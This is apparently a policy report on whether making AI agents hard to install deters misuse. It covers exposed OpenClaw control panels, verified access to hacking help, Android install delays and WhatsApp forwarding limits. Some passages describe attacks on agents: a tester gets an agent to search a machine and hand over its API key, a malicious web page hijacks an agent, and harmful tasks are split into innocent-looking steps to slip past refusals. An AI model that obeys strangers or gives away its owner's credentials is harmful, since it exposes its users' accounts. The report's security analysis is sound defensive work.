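Difficult setup probably makes some agents less secure, because people who can't get a safe configuration to work sometimes switch off whatever is blocking them. In early 2026, security companies found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach, although most still seem to have required a password or token. Easier installation alone doesn't solve the problem, since many of these panels were on rented servers, where OpenClaw was fairly easy to start but hard to secure.

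### How people end up switching off the protection

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the user gives the agent orders and changes its settings. By default, it opens only on the computer running OpenClaw, which is awkward for someone who runs the agent on a rented server and wants to use it from a laptop. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report by the security company Bitsight, describes what such a user is likely to do next.

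The installer asks whether OpenClaw should accept connections only from the same computer, only from devices on a private network, or from anywhere. A private network is the safest way to get remote access, but it takes extra work, so a user in a hurry accepts connections from anywhere. The panel then blocks the user's laptop, and the error message names a setting that turns off the check. After changing that setting, the user still needs a password or token, but the version Cruz tested accepted the single letter "a".

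Some users try another workaround that can be worse. They install a reverse proxy, a second program on the server that passes on requests from the internet. OpenClaw exempts connections from its own computer from strict login checks, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026). It then treats everyone who comes through the proxy as local, and a stranger may get in without a password. Setting up a proxy takes more skill than changing a setting, so a moderately competent user can end up with a less secure agent than a beginner.

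Cruz doesn't report how many people used each workaround, but it is easy to see why they would. If a private network takes two hours to set up and the insecure setting takes one minute, people will choose the setting unless they expect it to cause them more than two hours of trouble. Someone copying the steps from a video may expect no trouble because they assume nobody will find their agent. But in a test that Cruz cites, a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port received its first probes within minutes.

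Beginners can mistake working protections for setup errors. One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues wanted an agent to stop repeatedly asking for permission and wrote, "I feel like I haven't set things up correctly."

OpenClaw isn't the only program with this problem. *InferD* (2026) gives the example of Ollama, which runs open-weight models. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but its instructions for sharing a model among several users tell people to open it to every network.

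### How many agents could strangers reach?

Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describe two of the main scans, and Cruz describes another. The security blog CyberDesserts later searched Censys's data again for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The scans used different methods to identify OpenClaw.

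| Scan | Date in 2026 | What it looked for | Installations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Title of the control panel's web page | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Replies on OpenClaw's usual port, checked daily | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | The panel's icon, security certificates and domain names | 40,214 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Censys's own label for the software | 63,070 |

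Cruz's total includes every installation that appeared on any of the thirteen days, even if its owner had since taken it offline. Censys searched only for the program's two earlier names, so it would have missed panels that already showed the name "OpenClaw". SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations were at only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

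We can't tell from these figures whether the problem shrank. CyberDesserts reports a fall of about 53% by the end of March, but it compares Censys's count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 from later in February. Censys's own counts suggest that the number nearly tripled from January, although its two searches also used different methods. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 installations in late March, roughly eight times the 63,070 that CyberDesserts uses.

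Most of the panels Censys could reach still required a token, so a reachable panel was not necessarily open. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports more than 900 installations with no authentication in January, but Censys had seen only about 1,000 installations in total before the late-January surge. Either nearly all the early installations were open, which is possible because early versions could run without a password, or the 900 included some that required one.

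"Vulnerable" also had more than one meaning. SecurityScorecard classified 63% of installations as vulnerable but flagged only 12,812 for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's computer, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is 32% of the installations or 45% of the addresses. SecurityScorecard's page now gives 35.4%, which matches later figures quoted by the security company Penligent (15,200 of 42,900 addresses).

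Many of these installations were probably vulnerable because they were out of date. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), 78% still carried one of the program's earlier names, and OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the flaws that SecurityScorecard cited. SecurityScorecard also claimed that OpenClaw accepts outside connections by default, but according to the same analysis, this is true of the setup for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and not of the ordinary installation. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

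None of the scans shows how much of the exposure was due to difficult setup. About half of the installations in the March search were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and Tencent had been selling one-click installation since January. Easier installation may have increased the number of exposed agents by bringing in people who could start a server but not secure it.

### What an intruder can do, and why beginners struggle to prevent it

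Someone who gets into the control panel can use whatever the agent can use, such as its email account. They may also be able to steal the keys to other services, which OpenClaw often keeps in unencrypted files. When Cruz tried this on Bitsight's own installation, the agent handed over a configuration file that didn't contain the key for its Anthropic account. Cruz asked again, and the agent searched the computer and found the key.

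Outsiders can also get in through add-ons. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found 14 that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers. Beginners can't check the code themselves, and scanning software is unreliable. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an analysis in which three scanners checked 67,453 submitted add-ons. Of the add-ons flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three.

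A careful configuration doesn't help for long without updates. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), researchers filed 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an earlier flaw that let a malicious web page take over an agent even if its control panel accepted only local connections.

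Zheng and colleagues argue that non-technical users don't know about the risks, can't find clear instructions for reducing them, and lack the computer skills to follow the instructions they do find. The advice that users give each other often assumes those skills. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected 543 security suggestions from Reddit comments about OpenClaw. The most common were to limit what the agent can access (27%) and to run it in an isolated environment (17%). Both are sensible precautions, but they make the installation longer.

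### Problems that remain when there is nothing to install

Shome and colleagues tested two agents that needed no installation, Operator and Manus, so their study shows which difficulties would remain if setup were easy. The 31 participants, most of whom often used chatbots, each spent an hour with the agents. They attempted two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, and described their thoughts as they worked.

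The researchers identified five barriers. Participants misunderstood what the agents could do and what they needed from the user. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought Operator was handing back the whole job. People had to trust the agents with passwords and decisions before they had any reason to. The agents didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved, and some participants wished for a pause or stop button. The agents produced so much text that people missed the important steps. Finally, they were bad at recognising their own mistakes and limits, and sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working.

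Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure, and many users of Operator didn't realise that anything had gone wrong. Participants still rated the agents highly for usability, with average scores of 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and task. The study didn't test security, but someone who can't tell that an agent is stuck might also fail to notice that it is following a stranger's instructions. One participant, however, was reluctant to let the agent use a Google account.

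### What a host can fix

A managed service, in which a company runs the agent for the customer, can take over much of the work that beginners get wrong. But customers who rent a server with OpenClaw already installed usually still have to update and secure it themselves.

| Problem | What a managed host can do | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers reaching the control panel | Require a proper login | Who else gets the password |
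| Known flaws | Update every customer's agent | Little or nothing |
| Access to the user's computer | Run the agent on a separate machine | Which files to upload |
| Stolen keys | Encrypt them and restrict access | Which accounts to connect |
| Malicious add-ons | Check them and remove known ones | Which of the rest to install |
| Hidden instructions in emails and web pages | Filter some of them | What the agent may read, send and buy |

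The last problem is the hardest to delegate to someone else. An agent is especially easy to exploit if it can read private data, read material written by strangers, and send information out. An email assistant does all three, wherever it runs.

Packaged agents also did poorly in security tests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five packaged versions on 205 malicious tasks, such as finding passwords or copying out private data. All six carried out a substantial share of them. When both ran the same model, OpenClaw succeeded at 8% of the tasks that involved spreading from one computer to others, while Kimi Claw, one of the packaged versions, succeeded at 67%.

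Those percentages probably represent one and eight tasks out of twelve, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The tests measured what an agent does after it receives a harmful instruction, not how easily a stranger can send it one. A host could run an agent that follows harmful instructions more often and still be safer overall if the host keeps strangers out and isolates each customer's machine.

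Hosting also means that one company's mistake can affect all its customers. A similar failure happened at Moltbook, a social network for agents rather than a host, where one badly configured database exposed the details of more than 32,000 agents, including keys and private messages.

Companies such as Moonshot and Hostinger make money from easy hosted agents, so their assurances are weak evidence that hosting is safer. The companies that publish alarming scans sell security services, which gives them an incentive to overstate the risk. Nobody seems to have compared how often outsiders take over hosted and self-installed agents. The main argument for managed hosting is therefore that a company can apply six fixes a day more reliably than a beginner can.

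### How this changes the case for difficulty

Making an agent easier to install can increase the number of insecure agents even if the average agent becomes more secure. Suppose 10,000 people install an agent that is difficult to set up, and 30% of them leave it open to strangers, so 3,000 agents are open. If an easier version attracts 50,000 people, fewer than 6% of them can leave it open if the total is to fall. A managed service with a required login might achieve that, but a one-click server that leaves security to the customer probably wouldn't.

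Insecure agents also help people who want to misuse one, because an open control panel makes a working agent easier to steal. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner expects someone to combine exposed agents into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. Criminals can be just as careless with their own agents, as with the Cairn panels that had no login.

Difficult setup stops deterring misusers once an easy version is available, but the agents it left badly configured stay exposed until their owners fix them or turn them off. CyberDesserts found 63,070 exposed installations more than six weeks after Kimi Claw gave beginners an easier option, though some of them were probably new.

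Much of the setup difficulty that makes agents insecure doesn't deter misusers, because they can skip the security steps. An installer that automatically set up the private network, strong password and isolated environment would protect honest users and make setup hardly any easier for scammers.

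## Which deliberate frictions last, and against whom?

Deliberate friction lasts longest when a company enforces it on its own computers. Anyone can delete a waiting period from an open-source agent and publish the altered version the same day, but customers of a hosted agent can't change the host's rules. They can still switch to a downloadable model. In late 2026, the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best closed ones overall, and six to seven months behind at hacking, so a company that refuses to help with an attack can withhold a given ability for only about that long.

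### Who keeps the obstacle in place

If OpenClaw's developers made new users wait a day before their agents could send email, a few lines of code on each user's own machine would enforce the wait. A programmer could remove those lines and share the altered copy, and the wait would then affect only people who hadn't heard of that copy. Similarly, the lack of an installer stops being an obstacle once someone writes one and shares it.

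A hosted agent is different because every request passes through the host's computers. Customers can lie to the host or leave, but they can't delete its checks. These last as long as the host is willing to enforce them, which may not be long if the checks annoy paying customers. Microsoft temporarily withdrew its block on macros for that reason.

The law puts only limited pressure on companies to maintain deliberate frictions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act focuses relatively little on people who misuse agents. A code of practice for model providers is much more demanding, but it is voluntary.

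Friction in a phone's operating system or app store lies between these cases. The software runs on the user's own device, but its maker can update it remotely, and few people will replace it to avoid a nuisance. Determined users can often get around the friction by using another device or a route the maker has left open for programmers.

### What a service can ask of its customers

Accounts and payment details give a company something to ban. If a new account costs a misuser *a* and survives *k* attempts before the company bans it, each attempt costs an extra *a*/*k*. A $20 account that lasts for 100 scam messages adds 20 cents to each. If an identity check forces the misuser to buy replacement accounts in other people's names for $100 each, the extra cost rises to $1 per message. If the company also spots the scam after ten messages, the extra cost rises to $10 per message. Identity checks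 and monitoring therefore work much better together than either alone.

A spammer has to pay for a new account after each ban, whereas setup only has to be done once. An identity check also increases the risk of arrest, since the police can ask the company for the spammer's name.

Companies already check the identities of some ordinary customers. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes a rule for organisations that want to build on OpenAI's newest models. Forrester expects that developers will have to show a government photo ID and prove that they belong to the organisation, and thinks one aim is to tie each developer to a single organisation. That should also make it harder for a banned developer to return under another company's name.

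Setup friction mainly deters people who plan only a few attempts, while a usage limit affects only those who plan many. If each account had been limited to attacking ten websites a day, the 1,200 attacks in the largest Cairn operation would have taken one account four months instead of less than a month. Someone who wanted to break into a single website wouldn't notice the limit. A spammer can get around it by opening more accounts, so limits work better when accounts are expensive.

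Waiting periods are most useful when someone can act during the wait. For example, OpenAI makes people wait 48 hours before recovering a specially protected account with a recovery key. If a thief has stolen the key, the owner has two days to notice.

All of these measures also burden honest customers. Tiered access reduces that burden by applying the strictest checks only to people who want the most dangerous abilities.

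### Verified access to hacking help

Testing a company's defences with its permission takes the same skills as breaking in without it, so a model that refuses all such work is less useful to defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI keep stricter safeguards on ordinary accounts and relax them for people who can show who they are and what they do.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. One of them, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals on a paid plan can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

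Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

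Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Approved customers generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. It may also turn down an honest applicant, because it considers, for example, whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access.

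OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check, and access isn't available in every region. Daybreak Red, which includes models trained specifically for security work, is for approved organisations. OpenAI forbids customers to resell their access or build it into products for others.

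Both companies also try to make approved accounts harder to steal. This matters because some attackers, such as the man who copied a developer's installation of Claude Code, use other people's agents. Anthropic's Defense Access customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys for this work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a similar precaution at OpenAI, where individuals must sign in with a physical device, so a thief who has only the password can't get in.

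OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test in which the company sent its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login.

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

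Blue made almost no difference to these requests, because it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but the model itself still refused them. A criminal who got into Blue with a borrowed ID would have gained very little help of this kind. To get the rest of that help, they would have needed to pass as an approved organisation.

The test measures how often the models complied, not how much misuse the tiers prevent. Someone might get similar help from an ordinary account by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply.

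These programmes should stop nearly all casual misusers, since few people who want to attack a former colleague would show a company their passport first. A determined criminal could set up a fake testing firm, but without accreditation it would need at least a year and two certified accomplices to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so breaking into an approved firm might be quicker.

### A day's wait on Android

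Google is introducing a deliberate delay on Android phones. Its new rules require app developers to verify their identity with Google. People can still install apps from unverified developers, but they have to wait a day the first time.

The delay targets a scam that Forsythe (2026) describes in *Android developer verification*. Scammers phone people and threaten them with financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a loved one, then stay on the line and talk them through turning off the phone's protections and installing a malicious app.

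To install an app from an unverified developer, the user turns on developer mode, enables a setting and confirms that nobody is coaching them. The user then restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection. After 24 hours, the user confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Later installations each show a warning but don't require another wait.

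*Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that this process began reaching phones in August. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the verification rules took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They started with apps from seven participating stores, including Google's and Samsung's. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 and will extend to every source of apps over several months. A scammer is more likely to send a victim a link than to direct them to one of those stores, so the rules may not yet cover many of the installations that worry Google most.

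Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations, so most people will never face the delay. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) justifies the rules with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sources outside Google's store than in it. This is a reason to worry about those sources, but it doesn't show that a day's wait will keep the malware off phones.

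The wait could work well against this scam, because it gives a frightened person time to calm down or ask someone for advice. As with Microsoft's macro block, the extra work falls on a victim who gains nothing from it. But a scammer can phone again the next day, or register a malicious app under a stolen identity. The scammer could also avoid the wait by having the victim install the app from a connected computer using ADB, a tool Google exempts, though coaching them through that would be harder than coaching them through a few menus.

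A similar wait would do less to stop people from misusing agents. They want the software, so most will come back the next day, and anyone who chose to allow unverified apps indefinitely won't have to wait again. The delay might still help with someone who is acting in anger and will have calmed down by the next day. Android's rules don't affect OpenClaw on an ordinary computer, so a misuser could also use a laptop.

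Many developers object to the rules. The Keep Android Open campaign complains that developers must pay Google a fee, provide government identification and list all their apps, even if they never use Google's store. Google offers students and hobbyists a free account that needs no government ID, but they can share an app with only 20 devices. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* describes an open letter whose signatories argue that Google has no legitimate role in how people distribute apps outside its store.

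One of the signatories, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warns that registration could help Google protect its app store monopoly. F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, said the rules could put stores like it out of business, according to Android Authority (2025). Google replied that developers could still use any store or distribute apps directly. In a reader poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, but readers of an Android enthusiast site are not typical phone users.

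Keep Android Open also points out that Google delivers the installation process through Google Play Services, which it can update without changing the rest of the operating system. Google could therefore make the process harder or remove it at any time. The same control allows the friction to last, because Google can close a loophole on millions of phones. OpenClaw's developers couldn't do that for copies of their program that other people have altered.

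### Limits that slow a message down

WhatsApp's forwarding limits offer some evidence on small frictions that a company maintains. After false rumours spread through the app, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to five chats at once. In April 2020, it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times. A determined user could still forward those messages to every chat, one after another.

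IOL's *WhatsApp announces 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after implementing restriction* reports that forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. The one-chat limit had a larger effect on the highly forwarded messages it covered, which fell by 70% within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Both figures come from WhatsApp and compare one period with another, so other changes may have contributed, especially in the first weeks of the pandemic. People can also copy a message's text into a new message, which WhatsApp presumably wouldn't count as forwarding. Still, 70% is a large fall for a limit that requires only a few extra taps from each user.

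*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) examined WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit using a model of how diseases spread and WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulations, the limit could delay a message significantly, but it couldn't stop highly viral messages from spreading through public groups. Poynter (2019) quotes Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, as saying that nobody knew whether WhatsApp had tested the limit before introducing it.

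A limit on forwarding can delay a message without stopping it. In a simplified example, if everyone who receives a message passes it on to five new people, it reaches a million people in the ninth round. If they each pass it on to only two, that takes 20 rounds. The message dies out only if each recipient passes it on to fewer than one new person on average. With an average of 0.8, a message from one sender reaches about four other people in total.

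One person can use an agent to write to thousands of strangers. A host could limit how many new people each agent may contact in a day, which would slow spammers down and give mail services more time to recognise a scam. The limit wouldn't protect someone whose former partner is using an agent to harass them, because the harasser needs to contact only one person.

### What a host adds when it removes the setup

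Consumer packaging removes setup work, but it can also bring in a company that can watch for misuse and learn from what it finds. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its detection systems after studying the 832 accounts described earlier. Its most capable models now also have safeguards that block prohibited requests, such as those to develop ransomware, in real time.

A host can go further and give customers only a finished result. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a tool that lets customers scan their code with Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. A list of flaws in somebody else's software would also help an attacker, so the tool is safest when customers scan only code they own, as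 Anthropic intends.

Whether a hosted agent reduces misuse depends on what else is available. Let *h* be everything the host's rules add to a misuser's costs, including replacement accounts and a higher risk of arrest. Someone who can either use the hosted agent or install one themselves will choose whichever is cheaper, and goes ahead if

*v* > *c* + min(*f*, *h*).

Suppose self-installation costs $72 (*f*), the price of a home visit in China. A host that adds only $5 to a misuser's costs (*h*) makes misuse $67 cheaper. If the host adds $200 instead, this misuser will still pay the $72 to self-install, so the host's strictness has no effect. Once *h* is larger than *f*, stricter rules only lead people who know about self-installation to choose it over the host.

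Many casual misusers won't know about OpenClaw or won't bother to install it. They will use whatever agent is already on their phone, so a strict host can stop them. Misusers who do install an agent still face some supervision if it runs on a closed model, because the model provider can ban them, as Anthropic did with some Claude Code users. To avoid both the host and the model provider, a misuser needs an open-weight model.

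### How long until the same ability is downloadable?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

Suppose a company releases a model in January that can find a certain kind of flaw, and offers this ability only to verified customers. If an open-weight model can do the same by July or August, anyone can download it and use the ability without showing ID. The company's checks still limit access to whatever newer models can do by then. A permanent verification programme therefore always withholds roughly the latest six or seven months of progress, but no particular ability for much longer than that.

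The delay could be somewhat longer. Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use, and companies may give verified customers better models. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Misusers can rent access instead. The provider can then ban them, but they may find another with looser checks. Some members of crime forums also found open-weight models disappointing.

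For many kinds of misuse, the lag hardly matters because older models are already good enough. An older model can write a convincing scam email, for example, so checks on the newest models won't prevent that. The checks matter most for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

Those are also the tasks for which a few months' delay can do lasting good. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google, which has fixed at least one. An attacker who later gets an equally good model can't use a fixed flaw against an updated browser. No comparable fix protects people from a persuasive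 scam, so delaying scammers' access to a model mostly postpones the harm.

### Which measures work against whom?

In the table, E marks an effect that somebody has observed, often with a similar obstacle outside AI, and I marks an inference.

| Measure | How long it lasts | Casual misusers | Opportunistic misusers | Determined misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult installation of a downloadable agent | Until someone packages it | Probably stops many (I) | They can pay $14 to $72 to avoid it (E) | Little obstacle in the known cases (E) |
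| Account and payment | While the provider enforces it | Deters some, as when PayPal closed booters' accounts (E) | Raises the cost of each attempt (I) | Some use stolen accounts or keys (E) |
| Identity check | While the provider enforces it | Probably stops most (I) | Some go to a provider without one, as with age checks (E) | They can use a stolen identity or another model (I) |
| Usage limit | While the provider enforces it | Little effect on someone with one target (I) | Slows mass messaging, as on WhatsApp (E) | Little effect if extra accounts are cheap (I) |
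| One-day wait before installation | While the system's maker enforces it, but only once per user | May outlast a brief urge, though the evidence from gun laws is weak (E) | Little effect (I) | Almost no effect (I) |
| Verified access to hacking help | For each ability, until an open-weight model or a laxer provider offers it | Models refuse nearly all direct requests (E) | Stops those who can't find a workaround (I) | Delays them unless they can steal an approved account (I) |
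| Monitoring and bans | While the provider enforces them | Probably stop many (I) | Make large-scale misuse more expensive (E) | Push some towards less restricted models (E) |

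## Is it defensible to keep agents hard to use on purpose?

Keeping an agent hard to install is rarely defensible as a safety measure, because honest users keep struggling with it long after misusers have found an easier version. A deliberate obstacle can be justified if it restricts access to a particular dangerous ability, somebody can keep it in place, and defenders use the time it gains. Requiring an identity check before an AI helps with hacking meets these conditions fairly well, while leaving out an installer does not.

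### Speed bumps, checkpoints and potholes

The legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue for more friction in digital products in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*. They say that people need some resistance to stop and think, and that companies usually have commercial reasons to remove it. Their model is the speed bump, which lets every driver through but makes speeding unpleasant. They write mostly about social media and online contracts, and they value friction only as a means to other ends.

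Friction seems milder than a ban because people can still do what they want, and it can be easier to reverse, just as a town can remove a rubber speed bump. But Wright (2020) argues in *Time, Place, and Manner Restrictions on Speech* that any limit on when, where or how people may speak can equally well be described as a ban. Similarly, a one-day wait is a ban on using an agent today, and a difficult installation is a complete ban for someone who can't use a command line or pay for help.

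Friction may also stop people from acting on impulse. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2019) defends cooling-off periods for door-to-door sales, waiting periods for guns, and messages that ask whether you really want to send an angry email. It reserves the word "sludge" for friction that is excessive or unjustified. At Sunstein's figure of $27 for an hour of a person's time, a ten-second prompt costs each user only 7.5 cents.

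The third argument is that delay gives defenders time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability's first appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone else. Toner supports limited "precautionary friction" that lengthens this period, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, but thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive.

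None of these arguments justifies a confusing installation. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes friction that makes people think harder about a decision from cluttered or slow software, which frustrates them until they give up. Frischmann and Benesch draw a similar contrast between speed bumps and potholes. Both slow cars down, but a town chooses where to put speed bumps, while potholes usually result from neglect. Incidental setup friction is like a pothole because nobody put it there to slow users down.

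They also discuss sobriety checkpoints, where police stop every driver to find the few who are drunk. An identity check resembles one of these. A difficult installation tests technical skill instead, so it would keep out some people who intend to misuse an agent, along with a great many who don't, and would still let in anyone with the skill to misuse one.

### Who pays for the difficulty?

Making agents hard to set up may also keep out people with legitimate uses for them. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, can completely exclude some people with visual or cognitive disabilities. People who find computers hard to use may benefit most from an agent that operates one for them, but they may also be the least able to install it. Sunstein argues that poor and elderly people are also among those hurt most by sludge, or excessive friction.

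Exclusion will matter more as people come to depend on agents. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, describe AI systems as a new intermediary between citizens and public services. They cite a survey in which 21% of Australians said they had used generative AI to find information about government services, and they expect agents to start completing tasks for people too. Gardhouse and colleagues treat unequal access to the benefits of agents as a problem for regulators, and find that the EU's AI Act does too little about it.

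People who intend to finish a tedious task often don't. In a study Sunstein describes, people thought they had about an 80% chance of sending in a rebate form within 30 days, but only 31% did. Reminding them or telling them how few others had sent theirs in made no difference. Simplifying the process raised the rate to about 54%. Honest people who plan to finish installing an agent at the weekend may be just as overconfident.

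A host can exempt people who need an easier route by accepting a different kind of evidence or offering help by phone. Exemptions are much harder with a downloadable agent, because someone who installs it for a disabled user will probably install it for a fraudster too.

Setup friction can also hurt small defenders. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. An agent could help a school find its own security flaws, but a school without technical staff may never get one running, while a criminal group needs only one member who can set it up. A company can reduce this disadvantage by giving the school a finished list of flaws instead of an agent to configure.

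Friction can also protect established companies. Sunstein observes that officials who sympathize with a profession's existing members may not mind sludge that keeps newcomers out. If the law had required every agent's developer to verify its users, Meta could easily have afforded to comply, but a weekend project like OpenClaw might never have appeared. Exempting small developers would preserve competition, but misusers could then turn to the exempt agents. Requiring checks only for the most dangerous abilities would avoid some of this problem, since few companies train models that have them.

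Critics are right that friction barely affects determined offenders, as the recorded cases suggest. Its defenders can reply that casual misusers hurt people too, and that a measure can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. But if friction stops only the less harmful misusers, it can justify only a small burden on everyone else. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

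### Is difficult setup security through obscurity?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as requiring that the system work without being kept secret, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble". Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protecting. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Engineers call the opposite approach security through obscurity.

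Relying on people not knowing how to install an agent is security through obscurity. Hyundai and Kia owners had the same kind of protection until videos showed people how to steal their cars.

One reply is that obscurity can still help as an extra layer of security. Petitcolas points out that designers should assume the enemy knows their method but don't have to publish it. A wiki article also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the example of the German cipher machine Enigma, which was harder for the British to break because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors. On this view, a difficult installation is acceptable as long as the other safeguards would be good enough without it.

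This reply doesn't account for the burden on honest users. Enigma's secret wiring didn't make the machine any harder for German operators to use, whereas a difficult installation hinders everyone who wants the agent. Kerckhoffs's sixth principle is that a system must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules to remember.

Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. A company can cancel a stolen API key and issue a new one, but nobody can make installation difficult again once an installer is circulating. Identity checks are more like keys. Someone who knows how the check works still needs an account that passes it, and the company can close that account.

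### A break-even test

Let *H* be the harm an obstacle averts each month, after subtracting any harm that people do some other way instead, and let *m* be the number of months for which it works. Let *T* be the value of the time legitimate users lose and *P* the value of the protective uses they forgo, such as finding security flaws. The obstacle is worthwhile only if

*H* × *m* > *T* + *P*.

*T* and *P* cover the whole time that honest users face the obstacle, which may be much longer than *m*.

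People who give up count towards *T* as well. Someone who decides sensibly gives up only if setup is more trouble than the agent is worth to them, so they lose at most the equivalent of that trouble. Procrastinators can lose much more, which makes the test somewhat too favourable to friction. Protective uses need a separate term because other people get much of the benefit. If a clinic gives up on an agent that would have found a flaw in its records system, its patients are also worse off.

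Estimates like these are easy to get wrong. To show how much a sludge audit might reveal, Sunstein supposes that five million air travellers each save 20 minutes at security on four trips a year. He puts the total at 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion. The correct total is 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, worth $180 million at his rate of $27 an hour.

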